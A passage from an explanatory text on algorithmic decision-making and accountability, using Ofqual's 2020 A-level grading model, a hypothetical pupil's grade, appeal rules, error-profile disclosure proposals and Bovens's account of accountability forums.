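Here *C* is the school's past share, *q* is the share that national data would predict from this year's pupils' GCSE results, and *p* is the share they would predict from the earlier pupils' results. The proportion of this year's pupils whose GCSE results are on record is *r*. Suppose *r* is 1 and, for an A or better, *q* is 30% and *p* is 25%. The school's share then rises from 20% to 25%, five pupils get an A or better, and Maya gets her A. Her grade can therefore change with her classmates' GCSE results even if her own work stays the same.

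Small classes were an exception. If a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, based on this year's and past entries, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Ofqual explained that no statistical model can reliably predict results for such small groups. Teachers tended to grade generously, so this favoured pupils in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

### Four verdicts on one pupil's grade

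Maya's B is correct according to the specification, because the rule gives a B to whoever is ranked fifth and the exam boards applied it properly. Checking the software would reveal no error, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

Whether Maya's B is wrong by the facts depends on how she would have done in an exam that never took place. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, a later Ofqual study of unusual pupils, says that this "cannot be known". Ofqual arranged exams for the autumn, but an A in October, after months of extra revision, would not have shown that she would have got one in June. Maya's position is worse than the loan applicant's in one respect, because a bank can lend to some people below its threshold and see who repays, but nobody in the country had June exam results.

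The evidence about Maya's B is mixed. Her teachers knew her work and expected an A, and the model did not use that grade. But they expected nine pupils to get an A or better at a school where four usually do. If the class is no better than earlier ones, at least five of those nine predictions are too high, and Maya is in the middle of the nine. To show that the B was wrong by the evidence, she would need more specific evidence, such as an excellent mock exam or signs that the class was unusually strong.

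Her best complaint is probably that the B is wrong by the norm. People expect an exam grade to reflect a pupil's own work, but hers reflects earlier pupils' results. A pupil with the same ability and the same teachers' prediction might have got an A in a class of four at another school. The objection resembles the applicant's complaint that a bank should not hold her neighbours' debts against her.

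### Ofqual's defence and its search for unusual pupils

Ofqual also defended the adjustment on grounds of fairness. Some schools had proposed far more generous grades than others, and without adjustment their pupils would have taken university places from equally good pupils with stricter teachers. Ofqual's report compares the adjustment with the checks that exam boards make every year on teachers' marking of coursework. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day, although there are always some pupils who have a bad day.

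The totals support this. Teachers proposed an A* for 13.9% of A-level entries, compared with 7.7% in 2019. If the exams had produced the usual share, about 45% of those predictions would have been too high. There was also a sound reason for relying on rankings, since research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

The evidence that the model worked for individuals was weaker. Ofqual tested it on results from 2019 and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result. But an error of one grade can lose a pupil a university place. Teachers had also not ranked pupils in 2019, so the test used the order in which pupils finished in the exam, which was information the model could not have in 2020.

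The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts, but they did not join its advisory group because they would not accept the confidentiality agreement. After the results came out, critics also pointed out that the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensive schools. Ofqual had analysed pupils' backgrounds and found no evidence that the process introduced bias.

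Ofqual knew before results day that the model might not work well for very able pupils at schools with average results. Its study of these outliers describes how researchers tried to find them in advance. They looked for pupils who were at or near the top of their school's ranking, had received a different grade from the one their teachers proposed, and stood out from the rest of the school. They flagged 0.4% of entries when they judged the last criterion by earlier exam results, and 0.3% when they used the teachers' grades.

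The model could still have been wrong about some of the other 99.6%, because the search was designed to find one kind of pupil and would not have picked out somebody like Maya, who is fifth in her class. The researchers also could not tell whether the pupils they flagged had received the wrong grade, because they had no true grades to compare with and, as they acknowledged, their cut-off points were largely arbitrary.

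Ofqual could not simply have graded each pupil by her own GCSE results. Those results have a correlation of 0.57 to 0.71 with A-level results, so they account for only about a third to a half of the variation. Ofqual concluded that it could not identify and correct unreliable grades in advance, and that schools would have to challenge them on appeal.

### The grounds of appeal

At first, a school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong data, or if the exam board had used the wrong data or made an administrative error. Pupils could not appeal themselves, and nobody could challenge a teacher's judgement in ranking pupils. These grounds covered outcomes that were wrong by the specification, and those that were wrong by the evidence because an entry was false. If a clerk had mistyped Maya's rank as 15 and she had got a C, her school could have had the grade corrected to a B, but could not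 have argued that she deserved an A.

A week before the results, Ofqual added a ground of appeal for schools that could show past results were a poor guide to that year's pupils, for example because the group was exceptionally able. This let schools argue that the evidence supported higher grades even if the data contained no errors. Days later the education secretary promised that pupils could also use their mock exam results to appeal. Ofqual published criteria for such appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day.

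Data protection law might have given pupils another route, but Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Ofqual maintained that the grades were not automated decisions, because teachers had ranked the pupils and exam board staff had taken part. No teacher had decided that Maya should get a B, though, so whether Article 22 applied could depend on how "solely" was interpreted.

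The results appeared on 13 August and caused public anger and protests. On 17 August the government and Ofqual stopped treating the model's grades as final. Every pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, and Ofqual apologised for the distress it had caused.

Maya now had her A, though nobody had shown that she would have earned it. The new rule resolved the complaint that schools' past results were lowering pupils' grades. But it brought back the problem Ofqual had set out to solve, since pupils with generous teachers kept their advantage. At least 13.9% of grades were now A*, almost twice the share of the year before. Like Singh and Castillo's policy for prisoners, the rule gives people the benefit of the doubt but leads to more mistakes in their favour.

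### Who has to prove what

Neither Maya nor Ofqual could prove whether she deserved an A, so the result depended on who bore the burden of proof. Under the first appeal rules, she kept the B unless her school proved an error, but the final rule let her keep her teachers' grade without having to prove anything.

The burden of proof should usually fall on whoever can most easily get the evidence. Our applicant can produce her payslips, but only the bank can produce its model, its logs and its error rates. EU law on racial discrimination already shifts the burden once a person establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that it did not discriminate.

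Cofone and Strandburg propose something similar for opaque algorithms. They regard decision-makers, including some private companies, as agents who are supposed to act in the public's interest but also have interests of their own. A bank may put little effort into avoiding mistaken refusals, which mostly harm the applicants, and outsiders cannot easily tell. The proposal therefore works in stages:

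1. Every important decision system comes with a published *error profile*, which gives the rate of each kind of mistake, overall and for different social groups. Its owner also publishes how favourable and unfavourable decisions are distributed.
2. If one kind of mistake is much more common than the other, or if mistakes fall mainly on one group, the law presumes that the owner should disclose more.
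3. The owner can rebut the presumption by giving a good reason for the pattern.
4. If it cannot, it has to disclose further information, such as the system's objectives and training data. A regulator may see more than the public or the owner's competitors.

An overall error rate can hide important differences between groups. In one example, a system is wrong in 10% of cases overall, but its error rate is 3% for one group and 35% for the other. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22% of the total.

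Suppose that of the 80 mistakes in our bank's test, 70 were refusals of people who repaid and 10 were loans to people who defaulted. That would probably trigger the presumption. The bank could answer that it has to be cautious because a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns. A regulator might accept this or ask why the bank counted only its own gains and losses. Either way, the applicant would not have had to find the pattern herself.

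The proposal has practical limits, because a bank cannot tell which of its refusals were mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg accept that profiles will often be approximate, and suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, checking past decisions in hindsight or using the test data. None of these methods would have produced true results for the pupils graded in 2020. But Ofqual could compare outcomes across types of school, and the figures for private schools show the sort of disparity that would justify further questions.

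If the bank cannot explain its 70 mistaken refusals, it has to disclose its files, but the applicant still has to show that the refusal of her own application fails some standard.

Even full disclosure achieves little unless somebody can act on it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a bank that publishes a thorough report on its model has been transparent, but it is not accountable unless somebody can question the report and make the bank answer.

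CK's case shows what happens when one of these elements is weak. She could turn to a data protection authority and several courts, and by October 2019 she had won a final judgment. But the body responsible for enforcing it accepted the company's word that it had done enough, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what the company owed her. Ofqual, by contrast, faced consequences within days, but from politicians and public protest rather than through its appeals procedure. Its chief regulator resigned before the end of August.

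The forum also affects which standard applies. If our applicant complains to the bank, its staff will probably check whether they followed the bank's own rule. A data protection authority can order the bank to correct her file and explain its decision, and a court can find that it discriminated against her. None of them is likely to rule that a lender must give weight to what a loan would do for her. To bind the bank to that norm, she will probably have to persuade a legislature to adopt it.
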